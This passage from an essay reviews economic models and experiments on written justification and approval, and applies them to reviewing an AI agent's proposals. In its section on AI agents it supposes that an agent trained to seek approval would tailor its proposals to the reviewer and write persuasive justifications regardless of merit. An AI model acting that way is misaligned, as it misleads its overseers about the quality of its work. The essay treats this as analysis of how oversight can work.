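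The need for a record also changes what OSHA proposes. A rule that saves 14 lives exceeds OSHA's own threshold by 2, but producing the record costs the equivalent of 4, so OSHA drops the rule. Critics count such losses as part of what they call ossification. Stephenson replies that screening out these rules may be the very benefit of the courts' demands. His example supports this from the court's point of view, since every dropped rule saves fewer than the 18 lives that a fully informed court would require. But the screening is crude, because half of the rules that survive save only between 16 and 18 lives, and the court upholds them because the surviving rules save enough lives on average.

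Stephenson's model justifies demanding explanations for a different reason than the "won't write" argument does, because in his model the reasoning could be worthless as long as it took a lot of effort to produce. He makes this assumption to isolate the effect of effort, and doesn't believe that the reasoning usually is worthless.

Judges and agency officials don't describe what they do in these terms, which Stephenson concedes is a difficulty. He suggests that judges may feel that an impressive record shows serious commitment, and he points to opinions that remark on the size of a record. In one case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume" of an agency's proceedings impressive. The remark fits his theory, but it fits just as well with the ordinary belief that long proceedings produce better decisions, and he leaves the testing to others.

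The theory assumes that a record takes substantial effort to produce and that the reviewer can see that effort. Language models could undermine both assumptions. Stephenson considers the objection that a record might be too easy to produce to signal anything, and calls it an empirical question. The objection was fairly weak for an agency in 2006 because, as he says, a judge can tell thousands of hours of skilled work from something a few interns put together in a couple of days. A judge might not be able to tell the two apart if a language model wrote both.

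He also predicts that an agency that gets better at producing records will have an advantage only until the courts notice and expect a more impressive record from it. This adjustment works only while a better record still takes more effort to produce. If an agency can produce polished text of any length with almost no effort, the court can't restore the signal by asking for more of it. In the OSHA example, the court must again judge every rule by the average of 16 lives saved, so it strikes them all down, including one that would save 19. When justifications take little effort, a suspicious reviewer may therefore refuse everything, including the best proposals, which can no longer stand out, while a trusting reviewer approves too much.

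A reviewer could try to make the agent give something up for each request again, for example by allowing only five requests a day. The agent would then have to choose the requests it values most. But this helps only if what the agent values most also tends to be good for the reviewer.

Stephenson's model of agencies and courts requires only that their values partly overlap. In one variant, OSHA also gets a political benefit from the rule, which it values at anywhere from 0 to 20 lives and the court considers irrelevant. OSHA would adopt the rule for a combined benefit of at least 10, while the court wants 15 lives saved. OSHA can still persuade the court with a costly record, because a high combined benefit makes a high number of lives more likely. If the two benefits are independent, the record has to cost the equivalent of 15 lives. (Stephenson gives 10 because he treats every combined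 total as equally likely, but middling totals are more common than extreme ones.) If OSHA cared only about politics, the court could learn nothing about lives from any record, however expensive.

### Proposing the worse project because it will pass

Review can distort proposals even when the proposer and the reviewer agree on which project is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models a proposer who knows what each project is worth and a reviewer who doesn't. The proposer and reviewer disagree only about doing nothing, because the reviewer has an outside option, such as keeping the money, that doesn't benefit the proposer.

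The example has two projects. The risky one is worth either 1 or 7, and the steady one either 4 or 6, with even odds in each case. Suppose the reviewer's outside option is worth 5.25. The proposer recommends one project, and the reviewer either approves it or takes the outside option.

If he always recommended the better project, he would recommend the risky one only when it was worth 7, so she would approve it. He would recommend the steady one whenever the risky one was worth 1. In those cases the steady project is worth 5 on average, which is less than 5.25, so she would refuse it. A recommendation of the steady project is therefore less convincing, even though that project is worth more on average than the risky one (5 against 4).

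Now suppose the risky project is worth 1 and the steady one 4, and both the proposer and the reviewer prefer the steady one. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing their behaviour alone, the reviewer approves the risky project whenever it is recommended but the steady one only a quarter of the time. The proposer gets nothing if the reviewer refuses, so recommending either project gives him an expected payoff of 1 and he is indifferent between them. He recommends the risky project 40% of the time in this situation, even though both of them would rather have the steady one.

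His pandering, as Che and colleagues call it, is also the only reason she ever approves the steady project. Because he now recommends it less often when it is worth only 4, it is worth 5.25 on average when he does recommend it, just enough for her to approve it sometimes. She knows that he panders and can't do better by responding differently.

With these numbers the reviewer gets 5.7 on average. If she gave up her veto, the proposer would always pick the better project and she would get 6, so the approval requirement makes her worse off even though she uses it sensibly. She could get slightly more, about 6.09, by committing in advance to approve the steady project a quarter of the time. He would then lose nothing by always recommending the better project. But she would have to keep the commitment when he recommended the steady project, even though she would then expect it to be worth less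 than the outside option.

In this example, the proposer panders only within a narrow range, when the outside option is worth between 5 and 5.5. Below that range he is honest and she approves everything, and above it she refuses everything. But Che and colleagues find similar middle ranges in a general model with continuous project values, so the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

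In a 2010 working-paper version, Che, Dessein and Kartik list "choosing to be less informed" among the ways an organization might respond to pandering. This could work in the example because a reviewer who didn't know which project the proposer had recommended would expect it to be worth 6 and approve it. The proposer would then have no reason to pander, and the reviewer would get 6 instead of 5.7.

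Under the submission rule, a reviewer who knew less let more bad actions through, but here knowing less helps her. The results differ because the proposers have different aims. A reviewer can safely know less if the proposer ranks the projects as she does, but not if he wants actions that she would consider bad. Applying either result to the review of an AI agent's proposals is therefore risky without knowing which kind of proposer the agent is.

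Better evidence would undermine this model, but easier writing doesn't, because the model already assumes that communication takes no effort. Che and colleagues note that their problem would become trivial if the reviewer could observe what a recommended project was worth. A coding agent can sometimes build both versions of a feature and let the user try them, which a manager with two construction projects can't do. But it can't do this for advice about a distant or irreversible outcome, so the reviewer still has to rely on the agent's word.

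### Where an AI agent may not fit the assumptions

None of the three papers deals with AI, so the last column of this table is inference from their assumptions.

| Model | Proposer's aims | Proposer's knowledge | What an AI agent may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Rosenthal | The largest budget, or a target above the reviewer's | Exactly what the reviewers will accept | It may be able to change what happens after a refusal |
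| Submission rule | His own benefit, less costs and penalties | The chance of rejection | Writing may cost it nothing, and a refusal may not hurt it |
| Stephenson | Partly the same as the reviewer's | The policy's true benefit | Its effort may be cheap and hard to judge, and what it values may be no guide to merit |
| Che and colleagues | The better project, but never the outside option | The true value of each project | It may rank projects differently, or misjudge them |

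All four models assume that the proposer compares the likely consequences of the available options and picks the best. An AI agent's proposals may instead follow habits from training or the wording of its instructions. In that case, rewording one sentence of the instructions might change its proposals a great deal, even if raising the penalty for a refusal had no effect.

What an agent gains from approval is also less clear than what an official gains from a bigger budget. Suppose its training rewarded it for approval itself, whatever the action. In the submission rule, b is then the same for every proposal. If writing also takes no effort, the best proposal to submit is the one with the lowest chance of rejection, so the agent would only tailor its proposals to the reviewer. She could learn nothing about a project's quality from the agent's enthusiasm for it, so Stephenson's signal would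 fail even if writing a proposal took substantial effort.

The proposers in Stephenson's and Che and colleagues' models also know what their projects are worth. Stephenson relaxes this assumption in an extension where some agencies know no more than the court. He suggests that if a good record helps the court recognize informed agencies, uninformed ones will imitate it to hide their ignorance. This imitation takes an agency some effort, but a language model can write an equally polished justification with or without good evidence, and it may not reliably distinguish the two cases.

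Some of these departures would improve proposals. The only conflict in the pandering model is that the proposer gets nothing if the reviewer rejects every project. People who propose projects usually want to carry them out. An agent that was equally willing to do nothing could tell the reviewer that neither project was worth 5.25, and she would have no reason to doubt it.

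## Laboratory experiments on people who must justify a decision

The proposers in the formal models know their options from the start and work out which one will pass. They never change their minds while preparing a defence, though Judge Wald said judges sometimes do. Psychologists have looked for such changes since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify a judgment to somebody, and tell the rest that their answers are anonymous.

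According to Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, people feel accountable when they believe they may have to explain themselves to an audience that can reward or punish them, even if the evaluation never takes place.

### Known and unknown audiences

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know tried to think of objections in advance, which he called preemptive self-criticism. People who knew the other person's opinions tended to move towards those opinions, which is a form of tailoring.

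In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, tuition fees at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group answered anonymously. The other groups expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant. Some knew nothing about this person's views, and the rest had learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half of each group wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before rating the policy on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

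Two coders then scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side. A writer who scored 3 might say that some crimes deserve the death penalty but that courts can execute an innocent person. Higher scores required some attempt to connect the competing considerations.

| Expected to justify opinions to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, policies rated first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, policies rated first |
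|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Attitudes also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

Among those who wrote their thoughts first, people who didn't know the audience's views thought in the most complex way. Their average score of 2.05 was about half a point higher than the anonymous group's, but still below the 3 given for plainly acknowledging two sides. So expecting to talk with a stranger made people somewhat more self-critical, but not impartial about their own views.

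People who knew the audience's views moved towards them by about half a point or more. This shift appeared only among people who had written down their thoughts first, although the researchers had expected it to be quick and almost automatic. When the researchers controlled for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift shrank but didn't vanish. People therefore seem to have partly persuaded themselves of the audience's view by imagining how the other person would see the issue. A parks manager who describes his irrigation system as a climate project may likewise come to believe it, which the director would probably find harder to detect than flattery.

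### Writing the justification after choosing

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who rated the policies first. Complexity fell from 1.64 in the anonymous group to between 1.32 and 1.47 in the accountable groups, because people mostly listed reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Taking a position in private didn't produce bolstering, since anonymous people's thinking was about equally complex whether they rated the policies first or wrote first.

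Psychologists distinguish pre-decisional accountability, where people learn before making a decision that they must justify it, from post-decisional accountability, where they learn this afterwards. Hall and colleagues associate bolstering with the post-decisional kind. But everyone in the 1989 experiment learned about the conversation before taking a position. The people who bolstered knew they would have to defend themselves, and had committed to an answer before working out their reasons.

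A proposer nearly always knows about an approval rule in advance, but he may commit to a project before he opens the form. If the parks manager has already chosen a contractor and promised the neighbours a new lawn by then, he is in the same position as the people who rated the policies first. The form is then more likely to make him better at defending the project than to make him reconsider it. An approval requirement should therefore improve his choice more if he has to write something down while he is still comparing projects.

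Defensiveness can also affect how much money people commit. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw (1979) in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board of directors. This result suggests that strict review could increase requests for more money for failing projects when the people making them fear for their jobs, because dropping a project would mean admitting a mistake.

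### When accountability should make people think harder

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the existing research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

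Several of Tetlock's earlier experiments, summarized in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), fit this account. In one, people who expected to justify a verdict to an unknown audience no longer gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first. In another, accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence was more realistic.

A real approval requirement usually meets some of the conditions. The proposer knows about it beforehand, and the reviewer has a clear right to ask for reasons. But the proposer usually learns the reviewer's views before long. Even a new director's preferences become fairly clear after a few refusals. The self-criticism that Tetlock found may therefore be strongest in a proposer's first few submissions, before he starts tailoring them to the reviewer's preferences. Assigning reviewers at random could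 slow this shift if their preferences differ.

The requirement that the audience be well informed matters most when the reviewer knows less than the proposer. People who think self-critically are preparing for objections, and an audience that knows the subject can raise more of them. A manager who reports to an irrigation engineer has to consider water pressure and soil, whereas one who reports to an accountant needs only to work out a payback period.

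The main experiments provide much less support for the condition that the audience is well informed than for the condition that its views are unknown. The accountable people in the 1989 experiment expected to talk to another participant, and the instructions described only that person's opinions. Nothing in the instructions suggested that the other participant had any particular knowledge of nuclear weapons or university finance. Tetlock and Boettger write that people prepare for what a "well-informed audience" might say, but this is their interpretation of how people think, and they didn't vary how much the audience knew.

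The closest thing to a comparison comes from older research by Robert Zajonc, in which people expected to pass on their views to someone who knew nothing about the topic. Tetlock and colleagues report that this made people more prone to overattribution, the tendency to explain someone's behaviour by his character when his situation explains it better. Accountability made people less prone to it. If the audience's ignorance caused the difference, explaining an action to an uninformed reviewer could be worse than explaining it to nobody. But Zajonc's participants also didn't expect to defend their views, and that could also account for the difference.

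So an uninformed reviewer probably gets less self-criticism from a proposer, but we can't tell from these experiments how much less. Even if she knows nothing about pumps, she can still ask what else he considered or what would change his mind. Many users of AI agents are in her position, because they often approve code changes they couldn't have written. A good test would tell participants that the reviewer is either an expert or a novice, keep her opinions and authority the same, and compare the actions participants propose.

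### When more thought makes a judgment worse

People think harder under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, but they don't always think better. Tetlock and Boettger demonstrated this with 160 students at Berkeley, using the dilution effect, in which people make a strong prediction from a useful fact, then weaken it when they are given irrelevant facts.

The students had to predict the grade average of a student named Robert, on a scale where the Berkeley average was about 3.0. Some learned that he studied 3 hours a week, and others that he studied 31. Some also learned irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. The researchers had already checked that at least 80% of a separate group of students considered each detail useless for predicting grades. Half of the students expected to discuss their impressions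 in a taped interview afterwards.

Without the irrelevant details, anonymous students predicted a grade 0.58 points from the average, and accountable students predicted one 0.62 points from it. With the details, these distances fell to 0.32 and 0.11. The details therefore removed about 45% of the effect of study hours on anonymous students' predictions, and about 82% of the effect on accountable students' predictions. The pattern was similar when the students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

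When the additional facts pointed in the same direction as Robert's study hours, for example that he loved his courses, accountable students made more extreme predictions than anonymous ones, so they weren't simply playing it safe with answers near the middle. They used whatever facts the researchers gave them. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and so predicted poor grades. Another decided that his occasional tennis showed high energy, and raised the prediction.

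These students met most of the conditions on Lerner and Tetlock's list. They learned about the interview before they saw any evidence, they didn't know what the interviewers thought, and the interviewers wanted to know how they had formed their impressions. They did think in more complex ways, which seems to have been part of the problem.

One objection is that the students had some reason to treat the details as relevant, since people usually give facts for a reason. The researchers did tell them that the information might not be useful, but a student who expects an interview may not want to admit that he ignored half the page. Similarly, if an approval form has a box for community benefits, the parks manager will list some for fixing a leaking pipe and may start to give them weight. A longer form could then make his choice worse even if he answers every question honestly. Accountability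 should help more when people go wrong by thinking too little, such as by sticking to a first impression, than when one or two facts should settle the matter.

### The option that is easiest to defend

The experiments described so far measured opinions and predictions, but a proposer usually has to choose among several options. In "Choice Based on Reasons" (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option with the best reasons behind it. Suppose the parks manager is struggling to choose between pump A, which costs $12,000 and lasts 12 years, and pump B, which costs $16,000 and lasts 16 years. Then a salesman offers pump C, which costs $17,000 and lasts 15 years. Nobody should buy C, because B is cheaper and lasts longer. But the manager can now justify B by saying that it is clearly better than one of the alternatives.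 Psychologists call the resulting shift towards B the attraction effect.

If the salesman had instead offered a pump that cost $20,000 and lasted 20 years, B would have become the middle option. Simonson found that products tend to gain buyers when they become a compromise like this. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. This is direct evidence that having to justify a choice can change what people choose, but poor evidence that they choose better, since the manager learns nothing new about A or B from either additional pump.

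In 2013, Terry Connolly, Jochen Reb and Edgar Kausel again found that accountability to others didn't reduce the attraction effect and might increase it. Prompting people to think about how they might regret their choice did reduce it. They suggest that "it beats pump C" is a good enough reason for another person, or for a chooser who isn't paying attention, but not for a chooser who examines it critically. If they are right, asking the manager how he would feel if the pump failed might improve his proposal more than asking him to justify it to the director.

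Other researchers have questioned how far the attraction effect extends beyond the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that they found it when they described products entirely in numbers, but not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. This is a serious limit for studies of shoppers, but it may matter less for approval requirements, because many request forms reduce each option to a row of numbers. Many also require at least three options, so a manager who wanted pump B could add pump C to the list himself.

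Simonson's participants seem to have used the available reasons to work out what they preferred, so they may not have felt any conflict between the better option and the more defensible one. The proposer in the pandering model, by contrast, knowingly recommends the worse project.

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that what counts as a good reason also depends on the audience. In a simulated meeting, staff from several advertising agencies gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, saw research data on them and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown told some of them that they would have to justify their predictions. Account managers and researchers who were told this relied more on the data than colleagues who weren't, while creative staff who were told this relied on it less.

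Each group moved towards the kind of reasoning that its own department respects. Accountability therefore pushed colleagues in the same agency further apart, and Brown warns that it may make agreement harder. It also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of accuracy. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students became slightly less confident, so this effect evidently varies with the task or the people. A reviewer who takes a proposer's confidence as a sign of quality could easily be misled if the confidence came from having to justify the proposal.

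### Judges who write their reasons first

An experiment can go beyond judges' stories about opinions that "won't write" by comparing judges who write reasons with judges who don't. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) made this comparison with serving judges in China. Some of them received information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this information than judges who went straight to the decision.

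This is the best experimental evidence that having to justify decisions disciplines officials. But in a follow-up study, Liu got a similar improvement by making judges wait and deliberate before deciding. The benefit may therefore come largely from the delay, which gives dislike of a defendant time to fade. If so, a compulsory pause before the parks manager signs a contract might help as much as a form. Justifications that take seconds to write might help less, because they would remove the pause.

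In a third study, Liu found that judges' bias grew stronger when they left the writing to someone else, as many American judges do with their law clerks. Wald had worried that clerk-drafted opinions prompted little self-doubt. Liu's result further suggests that a judge may be more biased with a clerk's reasons than with none, plausibly because reading a competent argument for what he already wanted to do reassures him. A manager who asks an assistant or a language model to write up his project may be reassured in the same way.

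Liu's judges wrote before they decided, whereas Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, examined how judges justify a decision already affected by an improper influence. They first confirmed, again with serving Chinese judges, that factors outside the law can affect decisions. They then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result. This supports Schauer's suspicion that a judge who has already decided can usually find law to support the decision. A reader of the opinion would see ordinary legal reasoning and have little reason to suspect bias.

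Written reasons can also leave out a respectable influence. Chinese judges may not cite earlier cases as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that these cases played at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave judges a realistic case with access to statutes and earlier decisions. The judges usually opened the earlier decisions first and spent more time on them than on the statutes. These decisions seemed to influence their rulings significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. The requirement to give acceptable reasons affected what the judges wrote more than which sources they relied on.

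Lawyers expect written reasons to protect against bias. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that people also expect reasons to keep judges closer to the formal rules, and that earlier experiments hadn't tested this. The distinction matters for approval requirements too, because a proposal can follow the rules more closely without being better.

### Judging the reasons or judging the result

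A reviewer who has to approve an action before it happens can't know how it will turn out, so she can only judge the proposal and the reasoning behind it. An approval requirement is therefore mainly a form of process accountability, which means judging people on how they decided. Checking the results of approved projects later can add outcome accountability, which means judging people on how their decisions turned out.

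Laboratory researchers have mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. In an influential comparison of the two, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. They likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which gives him a reason to try harder but doesn't tell him what to do differently. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, count the study among those in which accountability brought people's stated probabilities closer to how often they were right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, cite it as evidence that outcome accountability discourages complex thinking.

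Chang and colleagues argue that short, orderly tasks favour process accountability because the best method for them is already known. They ran a much longer experiment in a tournament where people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The tournament lasted ten months and had 137 questions, and 1,850 people took part in the main experiment. The researchers gave them all the same training in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's scores depended only on accuracy, another's only on the quality of their forecasting process, and the third's equally on both.

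Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well the writer had applied the training. The other half came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who answers "50%" to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast. Its last column shows how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading one of the group's justifications.

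| Judged on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The forecasters judged on process were the least accurate and the most persuasive. When raters changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the justification. The persuasive writing therefore helped readers by prompting more changes for the better, but a reviewer couldn't take it as a sign of a better forecast. Similarly, a parks department that judged its managers only on their written requests might get more persuasive requests for projects that were no better.

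The evidence for the difference in accuracy has limits. The difference was clear for the group averages and grew over the ten months, but it was only marginally significant for individual forecasters and disappeared when the researchers used another measure of accuracy. More people also dropped out of the process group, especially among those who forecast alone, of whom 78% stayed to the end, compared with 86% in the outcome group. A different process score might also have worked better, because counting links rewards people for adding links, although the researchers didn't tell forecasters exactly which behaviour counted.

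Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters who answered to nobody did much worse than a group judged on outcomes, scoring 0.41 against 0.28. This comparison is weaker than the one between process and outcome. The researchers concede that they didn't randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. That group also had no training, though training made no difference in a separate comparison. Its members received no feedback on their forecasts, which by itself could explain why they learned less.

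Most proposers don't get a clear answer every few weeks, as forecasters do. The parks manager may not find out for ten years whether the irrigation system paid for itself, and he may have changed jobs by then. Where results do arrive quickly, judging people on both process and outcome looks like a sensible compromise, because individual forecasters judged on both were about as accurate as those judged only on outcomes.

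Outcome accountability also affects what people choose to propose. In a discussion of how to hold intelligence analysts accountable, Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could raise their accuracy scores by having analysts make more easy predictions. They cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Likewise, a parks manager judged only on whether his projects succeed has good reason to propose safe ones. Tetlock and Mellers say process accountability can fail too, by becoming a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

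### From a laboratory judgment to a real proposal

The experiments described here come from a large literature, which Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans reviewed in *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research* because governments had spent heavily on accountability systems with mixed results. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) screened 6,559 records for experiments up to 2016 and kept 211 studies containing 266 experiments. Many deal with auditors, negotiators, consumers or students.

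Estimating how large the effects typically are would take a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically. Chang and colleagues cited one in 2017 as still in preparation. The size matters because some of the classic results are statistically fragile. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, each average prediction of Robert's grades came from 20 students, and the extra dilution among accountable students was barely statistically significant. It appeared in both scenarios, though, which makes a fluke less likely. Repeating these experiments with much larger samples would be easy and worthwhile.

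Participants in most of these experiments had to answer, so even a very reliable result can't show whether people withhold weak ideas or how many good ones they give up to avoid the paperwork. Tetlock's students had to give an opinion on tuition fees even if they thought it wasn't worth defending. The parks manager can drop his project, and an approval requirement might change whether he does.

The audience in these experiments also had no power to stop anything. The students expected an awkward conversation, and accountable people in the 1989 experiment reported feeling more nervous and embarrassed, though they also had more fun. But they had no project to lose, whereas a manager who badly wants a project may work harder to find its weaknesses before the director does, or to hide them. The experiments are most relevant to justification discipline and tailoring, and much less relevant to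 anticipated rejection.

Finally, a measure of how complex people's thoughts are can't show whether they have become better at telling good actions from bad ones. Tetlock and Mellers make a related point about three analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are building nuclear weapons but make different errors. One may raise the alarm on slight evidence and another only on strong evidence, depending on which mistake they think their superiors will punish. An approval requirement could similarly lead managers to demand stronger evidence before proposing anything, so that they submit fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. To tell this apart from better judgment, researchers have to count both the good and the bad proposals.

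## Randomized trials of written justification in clinics

A doctor who starts to order an antibiotic can still cancel it, whereas people in the laboratory experiments had to give an answer. In a group of American trials that began in 2011, some clinicians had to write down their reason whenever they ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines. Nobody could refuse the order, whereas an insurer that requires prior authorization can decline to pay. Any effect of the writing therefore can't come from a veto or from anticipated rejection. These trials are about the closest evidence available for the case of a parks director who is known to sign every form.

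### How the prompt worked

The trials concerned colds, bronchitis, influenza and similar infections. Viruses cause most of these infections, so antibiotics rarely help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (2013), Persell, Friedberg and colleagues suspected that many of these doctors already knew the guidelines and that more teaching would do little. They designed a prompt to make doctors think about how colleagues would see the decision.

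The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic in the electronic health record and entered a diagnosis that didn't call for one. It began with a short summary of the guideline. To prescribe anyway, the clinician had to tick a box and type a reason into a free-text field. A notice explained that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the field blank, the software inserted "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, nothing went into the record. The prompt didn't appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses, because the guidelines were less likely to apply to them.

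A parks manager in this position could spend the money no matter what he wrote, but his explanation would stay in a file that his colleagues might open.

### Why a fall of 18 points is an effect of 7

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested the prompt for 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 practices. They randomly assigned whole practices because clinicians who work together might influence one another.

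The researchers also tested two interventions that didn't require clinicians to give a reason. With "suggested alternatives", clinicians saw a list of other treatments. With "peer comparison", they received regular emails with either "You are a top performer" or "You are not a top performer", depending on whether they were among the 10% who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Each practice received one, two, all or none of the three interventions. This factorial design let the researchers estimate all three effects using the same practices.

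Inappropriate prescribing fell 18 percentage points, from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%, among clinicians prompted for written justification. But it also fell 11 points, from 24.1% to 13.1%, in the control group. The prompted clinicians would presumably have improved about as much without the prompt, so it accounts for only the remaining 7 points, or 7.4 if they would instead have improved by the same proportion as the control group. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, a press release from a center where one of the researchers worked, mistakenly gives 18 points as the reduction compared with the control group.

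A seven-point reduction is still large. Without the prompt, the inappropriate prescribing rate would have been about 12%, so the prompt prevented more than half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would otherwise have been written.

The control group may have improved because all the clinicians received education about the guidelines and knew that researchers were monitoring them. In an editorial comment in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important*, the pediatrician Jeffrey Gerber suggested that the control group may have prescribed less because of the monitoring, which would make the interventions look weaker than they are. The 7 points are therefore the effect of the prompt on clinicians who already knew they were being monitored. An organization that introduced such a prompt where there had been no monitoring might see a bigger drop.

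Peer comparison did nearly as well as written justification. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 16 percentage points, about 5 more than in the control group, although these clinicians didn't have to explain anything. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect, but they may still have helped. Soon after the trial, clinicians who had been shown them prescribed inappropriately at 7.4% of visits, compared with 6.1% in the justification group and 14.2% in the control group.

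### A pilot with 28 clinicians

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a much less encouraging result from a small, year-long pilot of the same interventions at one Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among the 14 clinicians who saw the justification prompt, but it fell by 6 points more, from 29.4% to 5.9%, among the 14 who didn't.

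Both groups ended close to zero, and the group without the prompt fell further mainly because it started higher, so its larger fall isn't evidence that the prompt backfired. The clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions during the trial year, so one or two people with unusual habits could have changed the result. After adjusting for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of an inappropriate prescription or more than doubled them. The main trial's result converts to an odds ratio of roughly 0.4, at the edge of this range. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against an effect that large and almost no evidence for or against a smaller one.

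The pilot is more informative about the effect of being watched. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% among all participants, including those who received none of the interventions. It fell only from 35.3% to 28.6% among the ten doctors at the clinic who didn't take part. If participants had improved only by hearing about the prompts from colleagues, the other ten should have improved more than they did. Volunteers may be unusually willing to change, and the study paid them and gave them a short course on the guidelines. But the pilot suggests that people can change their behaviour a great deal when they know someone is measuring it, even if they never have to write a reason.

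### After the prompts stopped

At the end of the main trial, the researchers stopped all three interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the results. The follow-up's starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final rates, probably because the follow-up used a separate statistical model.

| Earlier intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start of the follow-up year | At the end |
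|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

After the interventions ended, the gap between written justification and control shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, and only peer comparison still differed significantly from control. Clinicians who had spent 18 months justifying antibiotics apparently didn't form a lasting habit or retain much of what they learned. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. If an approval requirement works in the same way, proposals will improve while it is in force but mostly revert once it is removed.

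### The same prompt for opioids

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) adapted the prompt for opioid painkillers in a trial of 48 practices and 22,616 patients with new pain who had not received an opioid in the past year. Clinicians in every practice, including the control practices, saw an alert with the guideline when they ordered an opioid. In half of the practices, they also had to type a justification that colleagues could read. Half of the practices received monthly comparison emails, and some received both interventions.

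This trial is a better test of justification than the antibiotic trial because everyone got the reminder. Clinicians in the control group prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients at the first visit, compared with 3.6% in the group that only had to write justifications. Using all four groups and adjusting for differences between practices, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.74 for justification, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.18. The best estimate is that having to write a reason cut prescribing by about a quarter, but it may have halved it or had no effect. There were too few prescriptions for a precise estimate because the prescribing rate was 3.1%, well below the roughly 20% the researchers had planned for. Justification also made no clear difference to how many patients were still getting opioids after three months.

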